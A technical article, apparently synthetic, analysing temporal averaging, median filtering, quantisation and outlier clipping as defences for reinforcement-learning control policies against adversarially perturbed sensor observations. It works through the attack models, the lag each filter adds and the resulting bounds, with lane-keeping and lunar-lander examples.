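# Filtering the observations of a trained control policy: temporal smoothing, median filtering, quantisation and outlier clipping as defences against perturbed sensor readings

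## Perturbed observations and where a filter sits

A control policy is a function that turns sensor readings into actions, such as motor torques for a robot, steering for a car or engine thrust for a simulated lander. The function is usually a neural network. Engineers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts the network towards those that earn more reward. As with image classifiers, a small, well-chosen change to the input can produce a very different output, so someone who can tamper with the sensor readings can make a competent policy fail.

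One family of defences leaves the policy unchanged and places a fixed filter between the sensors and the policy. Temporal smoothing replaces the current reading with the average of the last few. A median filter instead uses the median of recent values or neighbouring pixels. Quantisation rounds each number to one of a small set of levels, and outlier clipping pulls a value back to a limit when it lies too far from its recent typical value. Engineers have long used tools like these on noisy sensors, but noise chosen by an opponent is harder to handle.

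### The control loop

At each time step, a policy receives an observation from the sensors, either a list of numbers or a camera image, and maps it to an action. The action moves the machine into a new state, which the next observation describes. In LunarLander, a small simulated landing task common in this literature, the observation has eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for the craft's angle, one for its rate of rotation, and one for each of its two legs, indicating whether that leg is touching the ground.

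A classifier that gets one photograph wrong starts afresh on the next. A policy has no such fresh start, because each action influences the observations that follow, as Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out. A toy example shows the mechanism. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose the policy corrects a tenth of the reported distance at every step. If an attacker adds an error δ to the report, the next distance is

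x′ = x − 0.1(x + δ) = 0.9x − 0.1δ.

A single reading that is wrong by ε shifts the vehicle by 0.1ε, and the shift then shrinks by a tenth per step, so it affects every later step but does little harm. If the attacker adds the same ε every time, the shifts add up to 0.1ε(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = ε, and the vehicle settles ε off centre while its sensors show it centred. Random errors spread evenly between −ε and ε mostly cancel, leaving a typical displacement of about 0.13ε.

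Neural policies are less tolerant of errors than this. Their output can jump, for instance from the left engine to the right one, and a jump can put the machine in a state the policy was not trained on. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how, in robots that learn from human demonstrations, a small error leads to an unfamiliar state, and the unfamiliar observation leads to a further error. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for some tasks of this kind the error in operation grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. The theorem does not directly apply to attacks, because it concerns errors from imperfect learning, but one mistake leads to the next in the same way. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement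 Learning* (2026) likewise treats compounding along the trajectory as what separates attacks on policies from attacks on classifiers.

### The state-adversarial model

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description of the problem. It starts from a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a control task. The process consists of states s, actions a, a reward for each step, probabilities p(s′|s, a) for the next state, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns each action a probability π(a|s).

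The state-adversarial version adds an attacker, who replaces s with ν(s) before the policy receives it. The policy therefore draws its action from π(a|ν(s)), while the next state still follows from the true s. The paper's example is a car that plans its route by GPS and turns left because the turn is safe at the reported location, although there is a wall at the true one. Tampering with the GPS does not move the car, so it causes damage only through the action the policy picks.

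The attacker's reported observation ν(s) must lie in a permitted set B(s) around the true state, since otherwise the attacker could report anything. This set usually contains every observation in which each number is within ε, the perturbation budget, of its true value. For simulated robots, the budget applies to normalised readings so that one ε can cover both positions and speeds.

For a fixed policy, the reward that remains under the worst possible attacker satisfies a recursive equation:

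V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a)[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The attacker picks the report ŝ that minimises the immediate reward plus all later rewards that follow from it. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) bounds the resulting loss. If the policy's action probabilities shift by at most L for each unit of change in the observation, an attack of size ε lowers the policy's value by at most 2Lε(R + γV)/(1 − γ), where R is the largest one-step reward and V the largest value of the unattacked policy. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the bound by a hundred, which again reflects compounding over time. The bound is often loose, but it suggests that a filter should shrink the part of ε that reaches the policy.

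In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy needs only the current state. Zhang and colleagues showed that under attack, there may be no best policy among those that use only the current observation. In their three-state counterexample, the attacker misreports every state, and the normally optimal policy earns nothing while one that acts at random still earns something. Russo and Proutiere argued that policies with memory should resist attacks better, and their experiments supported this. A filter that combines several time steps gives a memoryless policy a crude form of memory.

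Filtering also complicates the attacker's task. In the 2020 model, the perturbation can depend only on the current state. When a filter averages the last three observations, the effect of a new perturbation depends on the previous two, so the strongest attacker has to keep track of them. The same mathematics still applies if the state includes the stored observations.

### How attackers compute a perturbation

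Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, first showed that such attacks work on trained policies. They perturbed every image given to policies trained on four Atari games with three algorithms. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Storing the image with the usual 256 levels of grey would round away such a small change, which helps explain why rounding looked attractive as a defence.

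Random noise within the budget is the baseline against which other attacks are compared, but it is a weak attack, so coping with it is an easy test for a filter. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues measured an average reward of 3,168 without an attack and 2,915 with random noise at a budget of 0.075. The strongest of their optimised attacks reduced the average reward to 734 at the same budget.

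Huang's team used the fast gradient sign method. The attacker defines a loss 𝓛 that grows as the policy turns away from the action it would have preferred, computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the observation o, and moves every number by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

õ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ𝓛).

The attack needs only one gradient, so it takes little computation, but it treats the network as if it were linear. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the result back within the budget whenever it falls outside. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library and benchmark for comparing attacks and defences on policies, uses ten steps of ε/10 by default.

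Both methods change every number in the observation. The saliency attack, which goes back to *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), ranks the inputs by their influence on the network's output and changes only the top few. The RoAd-RL version changes two numbers per iteration, out of the eight in a LunarLander observation.

Some wrong actions do little harm, so *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) designs attacks that aim for the most harmful ones. Many training methods produce, along with the policy, an estimate of the future reward that each action will bring. The attacker looks for a permitted observation that steers the policy to the action with the lowest estimate. In the simple variant, the attacker tries random perturbations and keeps the worst; a stronger variant follows a gradient. The attack's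 strength depends on the quality of the estimate. On Hopper, an attack guided by the estimate left over from training reduced the reward to 1,799, and one guided by an estimate that Zhang and colleagues trained specially for attacking reduced it to 779.

These attacks work one step at a time. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call them myopic because they spoil the current action, whereas a planning attacker might allow a good action now in order to lead the machine into a trap later. The attacker can also use reinforcement learning to plan. If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces their own Markov decision process, in which the action is the choice of a false observation and the reward is the negative of the victim's reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*,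 trained such attackers against simulated running robots and made the robots run backwards, whereas an earlier strong attack had made them stop.

An attacker of this type needs no gradients. It treats the victim's policy as part of the environment, which it only has to run and observe, and it can treat a filter in front of the policy the same way. This matters for operations such as rounding, which give a gradient-based attacker little useful gradient information. Training the attacker takes a long time, especially with images, where it must choose a value for every pixel. Sun and colleagues reduced the training time by having a trained component choose the direction in which to push the policy's action and a gradient-based component find the matching perturbation, so their method does need gradients.

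### What the attacker can reach, and what the attacker knows

Results on filters make sense only together with the assumptions about the attacker, and papers differ on most of them.

The most visible assumption is the limit on a perturbation's size, but limits with the same ε are not always comparable because they can measure size differently. Mohan and colleagues limit the change to each number when the policy chooses among discrete actions, and the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation when actions are continuous. The second limit is stricter at the same ε, because an attacker who spreads the change evenly over eight numbers can move each by only about 0.35ε. Other attacks make large changes in a few places. Huang and colleagues limited the total change over all pixels and found attacks on the game Pong that drew a fake ball below the real one. Of the three kinds of limit they tried,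 this one allowed the most damage for a given ε.

Attacks also differ in how many steps they perturb. Lin and colleagues attacked only when the policy strongly preferred one action over another, such as when the ball in Pong nears the paddle. Over five Atari games, this did as much damage as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many attacks. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for camera-driven agents that carry an internal memory from step to step, varies the timing systematically. The table gives results for one agent, Dreamer, under an attack on its learned model of how the world changes. Scores are averages over budgets from 0 to 0.12, and the top score is 1.

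| Frames under attack | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.585 |
| First half of the episode | 0.748 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.802 |
| Every second frame | 0.803 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.950 |

The three middle rows involve the same number of frames, and early corruption hurts most. This is partly because the agent's memory carries early errors forward, so the gap may be smaller for policies without memory.

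Sparse corruption affects only some steps or some readings, by any amount, while persistent corruption affects every step, usually within a budget. The distinction matters because a temporal filter compares each reading with its neighbours in time. A lone spike stands out from its neighbours, but a common offset, where the attacker adds the same error to every value in the window, does not. The lane example showed how much harm such an offset can do. Attackers can aim for this kind of consistency. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier methods for computing each perturbation independently of the last, and generates perturbations that depend on the preceding ones. Even an attack that treats each step separately may produce consistent errors by accident, since successive observations are similar and their gradients may be too.

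An attacker's knowledge has two parts, knowledge of the policy and knowledge of the filter. Most of the attacks above assume full access to the policy, but Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on a separately trained policy for the same game, and in most games these still did substantial damage. An attacker unaware of the filter computes perturbations against the policy alone, while an informed attacker, called "adaptive" in the literature, computes them against the filter and policy together. The ARB4WM benchmark runs both kinds of attack against the same image filters and uses the gap between the two results as a separate measure. A cautious evaluation assumes an informed attacker. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, note more generally that the attacker in this model knows the true state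 while the defender never does.

### Adding the filter after training or before

In the RoAd-RL library, the attack alters the observation, the filter processes the altered observation, and the policy uses the result to choose an action. No filter of this kind would help against an attacker with access to the computer's memory, who could alter the readings after filtering.

A test-only filter is added to a policy that trained without it, while a trained-in filter is present during training as well. The two can behave very differently even when nobody attacks. An averaged reading trails the true one by some number of steps, called the lag, and a rounded reading loses detail. A policy trained on raw readings has no experience of these distortions, but one trained behind the filter has had the chance to adjust, for example by braking earlier. The first thing to check about a test-only filter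 is therefore clean performance, meaning the reward or success rate with the filter on and no attacker.

Most of the practical appeal of filtering comes from using it only at test time. This requires no retraining, which can be slow and can go wrong. When Zhang and colleagues trained Hopper policies in the obvious way, under attack for half of the training steps, the reward without any attack fell from 3,168 to 174. Filtering also takes little computation. A three-step average takes two additions and a division per number, whereas a defence like the one that Venkatesh and colleagues study has to search through the possible true states before every action. A filter can also be attached to any policy. In RoAd-RL, it takes in an observation and returns an observation, with no access to the policy network.

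Because of that same separation, the filter isn't tailored to the details the policy depends on. Mohan and colleagues found that some of the filters they tested did more harm than the attacks.

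## Averages and medians over time: what the mathematics predicts

Temporal smoothing and the temporal median differ only in how they combine the last few observations, but they protect against different attacks. Short calculations on simple signals show which attacks each one protects against.

### Both filters on a falling height

Write o(t) for one number in the observation at step t, such as the height of a landing craft. The moving average over w steps is

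average(t) = [o(t) + o(t − 1) + … + o(t − w + 1)] / w.

The median over w steps sorts the same w readings and returns the middle one, where w is odd so that there is a single middle reading. Both filters treat each feature separately, so the height and the horizontal speed each have their own window. The RoAd-RL benchmark of Mohan and colleagues uses a 3-step average and a 5-step median, as do the examples below.

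Suppose the craft descends by one unit per step, so that its last five heights are 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6.

| Last five readings | 3-step average | 5-step median |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 (no attack) | 7 | 8 |
| 10, 9, 8, 7, 16 (last reading corrupted) | 10.3 | 9 |
| 10.5, 9.5, 8.5, 7.5, 6.5 (0.5 added to each) | 7.5 | 8.5 |

Both filters give the wrong height even without an attack. The craft is at 6, but the average equals its height one step ago and the median equals its height two steps ago.

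In the second row, the last reading is 10 too high. The average rises by a third of that error, from 7 to 10.3. The median rises by only 1, and would do so even if the false reading were a million. In the third row, every reading is 0.5 too high, and both outputs are 0.5 higher than in the first row, so neither filter removes any of this error.

### The full budget still gets through

The third row is an example of a general result. If an attacker can change every reading by up to ε, neither the average nor the median reduces the largest error that can reach the policy. The proof relies on two properties that both filters share.

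Averaging and median filters both preserve order. If every reading in one window is at least as high as the corresponding reading in another, the first window's output is at least as high as the second's. This is because raising some readings raises their average and cannot lower their median. Adding a constant c to every reading adds c to the output of either filter.

Let F be either filter, o the window of true readings and õ the window after the attack. Each corrupted reading lies between o − ε and o + ε, so order preservation gives

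F(o − ε) ≤ F(õ) ≤ F(o + ε),

and the offset property turns this into

F(o) − ε ≤ F(õ) ≤ F(o) + ε.

However long the window is, the attacker can therefore move the output by at most ε, and can reach that limit by adding ε to every reading.

The proof uses only the two properties, so it covers any filter that has them, including the minimum, the maximum and every weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Exponential smoothing, which gives older readings steadily less weight, is one such average. *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem for Homogeneous, Monotone Functions* (Gaubert and Gunawardena) cites a converse due to Crandall and Tartar, that a function must preserve order if it shifts with a common offset and never enlarges the largest error. For the median alone, *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Rousseeuw, 2005) states that moving the observations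 by at most δ changes the median by at most δ.

Any filter that ignored an offset common to all its readings would also ignore the craft's real height. A craft at height 6 whose sensor reads 0.5 too high produces the same readings as a craft at 6.5 with an accurate sensor. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, makes the same argument for robots that combine several predictions of the same action: if every prediction contains the same error, the mean, the median and any other quantile contain it too. To detect such an error, the defender needs something outside the window, such as a second sensor or a model of how the craft moves.

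A steady attack therefore does as much long-run harm to control with these filters as without them. The average and the median of a constant are that constant, so with either filter the resting point of the lane-keeping vehicle in the previous section is still ε off centre. The filters also do not improve the bound by Russo and Proutiere, in which the loss grows in proportion to ε.

### Errors that change quickly

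Although the average lets the full ε through, the attacker cannot reach it at once or reverse it at once. *Moving Average Filters*, a chapter of The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing, describes a fast way to compute the average: take the previous output, add the newest reading and subtract the one that leaves the window, each divided by w. The same rule applies to the errors. If δ(t) is the error in the reading at step t, the error in the output changes by

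[δ(t) − δ(t − w)] / w

from one step to the next, which is at most 2ε/w. Without the filter, the error can jump from −ε to +ε, a change of 2ε, in a single step. Behind a 3-step average, the same reversal takes three steps. An attack that starts from clean readings is also slow to build up, with output errors of ε/3, 2ε/3 and then ε.

An attacker who reverses direction at every step loses most of the perturbation budget to averaging. If the true height stays constant and the errors alternate between +ε and −ε, every window of three readings contains two errors of one sign and one of the other, so the average error is +ε/3 or −ε/3.

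The 5-step median gives no such protection. When the newest error is positive, so are the errors two and four steps earlier. Three of the five errors are then positive, so the median is the true height plus ε. One step later, three of the five are negative, and the median is the true height minus ε. The alternating error therefore passes through at full size and without delay, as it does for every odd window length.

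Gallagher and Wise (1981), in *A theoretical analysis of the properties of median filters*, showed that the key condition for a median filter to leave a signal unchanged is local monotonicity, meaning that the signal only rises or only falls over short stretches. Eberly, Longbotham and Aragon (1991), in *Complete classification of roots to one-dimensional median and rank-order filters*, completed the classification by showing that the other unchanged signals are periodic, like the alternating signal. For the shorter 3-point median, *Generalized Methods and Solvers for Noise Removal from Piecewise Constant Signals* (2010) proves that the filter never enlarges the jump between neighbouring values, though it may leave the jump unchanged.

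The monotone case matters more for control, because much of what a moving machine measures rises or falls steadily. If the attacker can change each reading of the descending craft's height by at most 0.1, the readings still fall at every step, because each true height is a full unit below the last. The 5-step median is then always the reading from two steps ago, including its error, so it delays the signal without filtering it. This happens whenever the true value keeps moving in one direction by more than 2ε per step, so the median helps least against small budgets, even though they look easiest to defend against. The average is linear, so its output is the average of the true heights plus the average of the errors, whether or not the craft is moving.

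The table compares the filters on a constant true reading, where the median is at its best.

| Error in the readings | Error after the 3-step average | Error after the 5-step median |
|---|---|---|
| ε at every step | ε | ε |
| +ε and −ε in turn | +ε/3 and −ε/3 in turn | +ε and −ε in turn |
| ε at every second step | ε/3 and 2ε/3 in turn | 0 and ε in turn |
| ε at every third step | ε/3 | 0 |
| One error of any size E | E/3 for three steps | 0 |
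| Independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ | 0.58σ | 0.54σ |

The last row shows why random noise is an easy test for these filters. Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging w readings reduces them by a factor of √w. A median of five readings reduces them to 0.54σ, compared with 0.45σ for an average of five.

How much averaging helps therefore depends on how often the attack changes direction. A gradient-based attack may push a reading the same way for many steps, but it may also flip back and forth, for instance when a craft hovers near the point where its policy switches between the left and right engines. An attacker who knows about the averaging can keep pushing one way.

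### Large errors in a few readings

A median is better suited than an average to sparse corruption. Statisticians measure resistance to such errors by the breakdown point, the smallest share of a filter's inputs that, if corrupted, can move its output arbitrarily far.

A single bad reading can move an average arbitrarily far if the size of its error is unbounded. An error E in one of w readings moves the output by E/w, so an attacker can offset the averaging by making the error w times as large. As the window grows, one reading's share of the total approaches zero, so the average has a breakdown point of zero in the limit.

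The output of a 5-step median filter stays within the range of the clean readings if at most two of the five readings are corrupted, no matter how large the false values are. Jiang explains this by rank. The median is the third-smallest value, and at most two of the three smallest values are corrupted, so at least one clean reading lies at or below the median. By the same reasoning, at least one clean reading lies at or above it. If three readings are corrupted, the attacker can set the output to any value.

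Published breakdown points for small windows can look inconsistent because authors define them differently. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses the largest share of corrupted readings that an estimator tolerates, which is 2/5 for a median of five and 0 for a mean. The bound that Rousseeuw quotes uses the smallest share that breaks the estimator, which is 3/5 for a median of five. For the median, both figures approach one half as the window grows.

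If adding a constant to every reading adds the same constant to a filter's output, that filter cannot do better than the median on this measure, a result that Rousseeuw credits to Donoho (1982). Suppose such a filter tolerated three corrupted readings out of five, and a large number b is added to three of five clean readings. If those three readings are false, the output should stay near its original value. But the same five numbers also arise if all the true readings are b higher and the attacker has lowered two of them by b, in which case the output should be near the original value plus b. When b is large enough, the output cannot be near both values. The median also has the smallest worst-case bias when clean values follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, a result that *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) attributes to Huber (1964).

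These theorems come from statistics, where the clean values are usually repeated measurements of one fixed quantity. In a control loop, the quantity changes while the window fills, so an output within the range of the clean readings can still be considerably wrong. Suppose the heights in the window are 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the attacker replaces the newest two with very large numbers. The median is then 10, the height four steps ago. This is within the range of the remaining clean readings, so the guarantee holds, but the craft is now at 6. The faster the true value changes, the wider the range of clean readings and the larger the error the attacker can cause.

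The effect of a smoothed spike also depends on the system that the policy controls. In the lane-keeping example, a single reading that is off by ε displaces the vehicle by 0.1ε. A 3-step average spreads the error over three steps, but the three smaller wrong corrections add up and still displace the vehicle by 0.096ε at most. A 5-step median removes the error entirely if the vehicle was resting at the centre. Averaging helps more against a spike if the policy's output jumps at some threshold, because an error of ε/3 may not cross a threshold that an error of ε would.

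The median is therefore better against occasional large errors, such as dropped camera frames or an attacker with intermittent access. The average is better against persistent small errors that keep changing direction, and neither helps against persistent errors that all point the same way. Mohan and colleagues found that averaging usually did better in their benchmark and took this as a sign that the perturbations were correlated over time. A simpler possible explanation is that their median used a longer window than their average, so its output was one step older on a steadily changing signal.

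### Lag

The price of both filters is the delay visible in the first row of the height example. The readings in a window of w steps have ages 0, 1, 2 and so on up to w − 1, so their mean age is (w − 1)/2. On a steadily changing signal, the average lags by exactly that many steps, and the median, which returns the middle reading, does too. DSP First, a textbook on signal processing, gives the same figure for a 5-point running average, a delay of two samples. The resulting error is

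error = speed × lag.

When a craft descends one unit per step, a 3-step average of its altitude is one unit too high and a 5-step median is two units too high. At three units per step, the errors are three and six units. Even at the slower speed, and with no attack, both filters introduce a larger error than an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could add.

Lengthening an averaging window increases lag faster than it reduces noise. The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing gives the example of a 100-point average, which reduces random noise by a factor of ten. In a control loop, that average would trail the true value by 49.5 steps. Chemists and audio engineers can often avoid this lag by centring the window on the point of interest, so that it contains as many later readings as earlier ones. A controller cannot do this because it has to act before the later readings exist.

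When a signal doesn't move steadily, averages and medians distort it in other ways. In *DSP First*'s example, a 5-point average delays an oscillation with a period of ten samples and reduces it to 65% of its true size. A median cuts off turning points. If the height falls from 12 to 8 and then climbs again, one unit per step, a 5-step median never goes below 9.

The two filters respond differently to a sudden change. When one of LunarLander's legs touches the ground, its contact reading switches from 0 to 1. A 3-step average outputs 1/3, then 2/3, then 1. A policy trained on the raw readings has only received 0 or 1 for this value, so its network may respond unpredictably to the fractions. A 5-step median outputs 0, 0 and then 1, so the change arrives two steps late but every value is one the policy was trained on. The observation as a whole can still be unfamiliar, because the median filters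 each number separately and may combine a height from two steps ago with a speed from the current step.

A designer might try to correct the lag by extrapolating. The 3-step average of the descending height was 8 one step ago and is 7 now. Continuing the trend by one more step gives 2 × 7 − 8 = 6, the true height. Written out in terms of the raw readings, the corrected filter is

[2o(t) + o(t − 1) + o(t − 2) − o(t − 3)] / 3.

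The last weight is negative, so an attacker who raises the three newest readings by ε and lowers the oldest by ε moves the output by 5ε/3, which is two thirds more than the change to any one reading. Without the correction, the filter never enlarges an error.

No choice of weights avoids this trade-off. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the lag is the weighted mean age of the readings, which is zero only if the newest reading has all the weight and nothing is filtered. Any other weighted average of the readings with no lag must therefore have at least one negative weight. It then does not preserve order, so by the converse that Gaubert and Gunawardena cite, it must enlarge some errors.

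### Delay inside a feedback loop

A late reading does more damage in a control loop than on a display, because the policy corrects errors that it may already have corrected. Let the lane-keeping policy be more aggressive and correct a fraction k of the reported distance at every step:

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k · y(t),

where x is the vehicle's distance from the centre and y is the reading that reaches the policy. If y is the current distance, the vehicle returns to the centre for any k between 0 and 2. With a pure delay of one step, k has to stay below 1, and with a delay of two steps it has to stay below about 0.62. Above these limits, the vehicle swings from side to side in ever wider arcs. The 3-step average is gentler than a pure delay of the same length, because part of its output is the current reading, and it allows any k below 1.5.

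Suppose k = 0.8, there is no attack, and a vehicle has been one unit off centre long enough to fill the window. The corrections now start.

- Without a filter, the distance shrinks from 1 to 0.2, then to 0.04 and so on.
- With the 3-step average, the vehicle overshoots to 0.60 on the other side and then settles.
- With the 5-step median, it overshoots to 1.56 on the other side, swings back to 1.68 and then out to 1.82, with each swing 8% larger than the last.

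The median has made a stable controller unstable. At the original setting of k = 0.1, all three versions settle, so a filter's lag does little harm to a policy that makes gentle corrections but can destabilise one that reacts sharply. Neural policies for legged robots and landing craft often react sharply, and their designers rarely know where the stability limit lies, so they have to measure it by running the policy with the filter on.

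Research on delayed observations gives an idea of the possible losses. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, describes this situation, in which a policy receives the state from τ steps ago, and warns of significant losses in rapidly changing systems. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays* (2024) reports scores for simulated robots with a delay of five steps, relative to the score of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, without delay. An extended version of soft actor-critic, trained with the delay for a million steps, reached 0.18 on Ant, a four-legged robot, and 0.35 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. On another task it reached 1.02, slightly above the score without delay.

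An 11-step window, longer than either filter considered here, has a lag of five steps. The low scores also partly reflect the difficulty of learning with a delay, since the best specialised methods in the same comparison reached 0.96 on Ant and 1.07 on HalfCheetah. The robots could thus do well with late readings if their training dealt with the delay properly, but a policy that is filtered only at test time has not been trained for the delay.

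The loss does not always grow smoothly with the lag. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) proves that, for any delay d, there is a decision problem in which a delay of d steps causes no loss but a delay of d + 1 steps causes a fixed loss. With a delay of d, the policy observes the crucial state just in time to choose the right action. With one more step, any policy has to guess and is wrong half the time. A filter that lags by one step may therefore be harmless in a task where a two-step lag does harm.

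### Policies that have a memory

The account so far assumes that the policy sees one filtered observation at a time. Many policies also use earlier observations, either by taking the last few together as input (frame stacking) or by carrying an internal memory from step to step (a recurrent network). Both kinds can estimate speed from successive positions, which policies that work from camera images commonly have to do.

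Averaging does reduce the worst-case error for such a policy. An attacker who raises one position reading by ε and lowers the previous one by ε changes the apparent speed by 2ε per step. With a 3-step average, the position error can change by only 2ε/3 between steps, so the worst-case speed error falls to a third. A median can still pass the full 2ε. If the machine measures speed with a separate sensor, however, the attacker can add a steady offset to that reading, and averaging gives no protection.

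A policy with memory can also compensate for lag. If it sees the averages 8 and 7, it can learn by itself to extrapolate to 6. It can do better if it also remembers its own actions, since these largely determine how the machine has moved since the reading. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) includes this remedy among its comparison methods for delayed observations. A learned model predicts the present state from the delayed state and the agent's actions, and the policy receives the prediction as an additional input.

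Undoing the lag can undo the protection as well. The extrapolated average passes up to 5ε/3, as calculated above. Extrapolating a 5-step median by two steps is riskier, because it multiplies the difference between successive outputs by two and can pass up to 5ε. With a longer memory, a policy could even reverse the averaging completely. The change between two successive 3-step averages is a third of the difference between the newest reading and the one from three steps earlier, so

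o(t) = o(t − 3) + 3[average(t) − average(t − 1)].

A policy that knows the first few readings can recover all later ones, including their errors, from the running averages. Training without an attacker rewards the use of more recent information, so a recurrent policy trained on averaged readings might learn to approximate this recovery. It could not do the same with a median filter, because the filter completely removes an isolated spike on a constant signal.

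A policy may not learn to use its memory this way. In experiments with random delays, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) found that an agent with stacked observations did well in simpler tasks but failed in those with larger observations, such as a simulated humanoid. If the filter is added only after training, the policy cannot learn to compensate for it, and stacking can prolong the effect of an error. A corrupted raw reading stays in a stack of three frames for three steps. If each frame is a 3-step average, the same reading affects the policy's input for five steps.

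## Quantisation and outlier clipping: what the mathematics predicts

Averages and medians combine a reading with earlier ones, which adds lag. Quantisation uses only the current reading, so it adds no lag, but it discards detail. Outlier clipping uses earlier readings only to set limits, and any reading inside the limits passes through unchanged.

### Rounding to a grid

Uniform rounding with step D replaces each number by the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels. If the levels are the multiples of D, then

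q(o) = D · round(o/D).

Rounding to the nearest level changes a reading by at most D/2, where D is the step between levels. With b bits there are 2ᵇ levels, and if these cover the range from −1 to 1, including both ends, then D = 2/(2ᵇ − 1). Mohan and colleagues use 4 bits, which on this range gives 16 levels, a step of 0.133 and a rounding error of up to 0.067. This is more than the largest budget in their benchmark, 0.05.

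Quantisation as a defence comes from image classification, where *Feature Squeezing* (2017) hypothesised that using fewer than the usual 256 shades of grey would give an attacker fewer opportunities without making the classifier less accurate. If the true and perturbed values round to the same level, quantisation removes the perturbation completely.

If the clean and perturbed readings round to different levels, the perturbation can grow. With levels at the multiples of 0.133, a reading of 0.06 becomes 0 and a reading of 0.07 becomes 0.133, so an attack of size 0.01 reaches the policy as an error of 0.133. Unlike averages and medians, which never enlarge an error, rounding can do so because adding a constant to the reading does not always add the same constant to the output.

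### A bound on the lost value

Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound that shows what a filter of this kind has to achieve. Let T₁ be the filter used in training and T₂ the filter used in operation, where either may leave the observation unchanged. Then

largest loss in value ≤ ζ · max ‖T₁(s) − T₂(ŝ)‖.

The maximum is over all true states s and all observations ŝ that the attacker may report for them, and the bars denote Euclidean length. The loss is the policy's value with T₁ and no attacker minus its value with T₂ under the strongest attacker.

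The proof has three steps. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that the loss is at most a constant α times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the perturbation. This distance is the most by which the two can disagree about the probability of any set of actions. The second step assumes that the policy draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance, in which case the distance is at most proportional to the gap between the two mean actions. The third assumes a smooth policy, whose mean action moves by at most K for each unit of change in its input. If every component of the action has standard deviation σ, the steps combine to give

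ζ = αK/(2σ).

ζ depends on the policy through K and σ, although Luu and colleagues call it independent of the policy. It is large for a policy that reacts sharply to changes in its observations or acts with little randomness, and the bound is infinite for a deterministic policy. The assumptions also exclude many policies in use. The variance of the soft actor-critic policies in the same paper's experiments changes with the state, and a LunarLander policy that chooses among four engine commands is not Gaussian.

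The constant α is large as well. In the theorem by Zhang and colleagues, it equals 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest one-step reward R. With γ = 0.99, this is about 19,800R, although the values of two policies can never differ by more than 200R. The bound is therefore informative only if the attack changes the action probabilities by less than about one percentage point. It can't predict scores, but it gives a design rule that the filtered version of the perturbed observation should be close to what the policy would have received without an attack.

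The rule is not sufficient by itself. A filter that turned every observation into the same number would satisfy it perfectly, since no attack could change the output, but the policy would be useless. The bound applies to the loss relative to the policy's clean performance with its training filter in place, so a designer has to check that clean performance separately.

### Rounding only at test time

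If the policy trained on raw readings, T₁ leaves the state unchanged and T₂ rounds. The attacker moves the reading by up to ε, and rounding can then move it by another D/2 in the same direction. The largest error in each number therefore rises from ε to

ε + D/2.

With 4 bits and a budget of 0.05, the bound on the error is 0.117 instead of 0.05. Even without an attacker, rounding introduces errors of up to 0.067. In some states rounding moves a perturbed reading back towards its true value, but the bound gives no reason to expect this, and Mohan and colleagues measured large losses in LunarLander when rounding was applied only at test time.

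Over time, such errors can keep the lane-keeping vehicle, which corrects a tenth of the reported distance at each step, away from the centre. If the levels are the multiples of 0.133, every distance below 0.067 rounds to zero, so the vehicle can stay up to that far off centre uncorrected. If an attacker adds 0.05 to each reading, a vehicle approaching from the negative side stops between 0.10 and 0.12 from the centre. Without the filter, it would settle 0.05 from the centre.

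The position of the levels also matters. Sixteen levels that include both −1 and 1 do not include zero, and the two nearest to it are −0.067 and 0.067. The vehicle therefore never receives a reading of zero and zigzags around the centre in small steps. Under the same attack it zigzags around a point 0.05 off centre, so the filter does not help.

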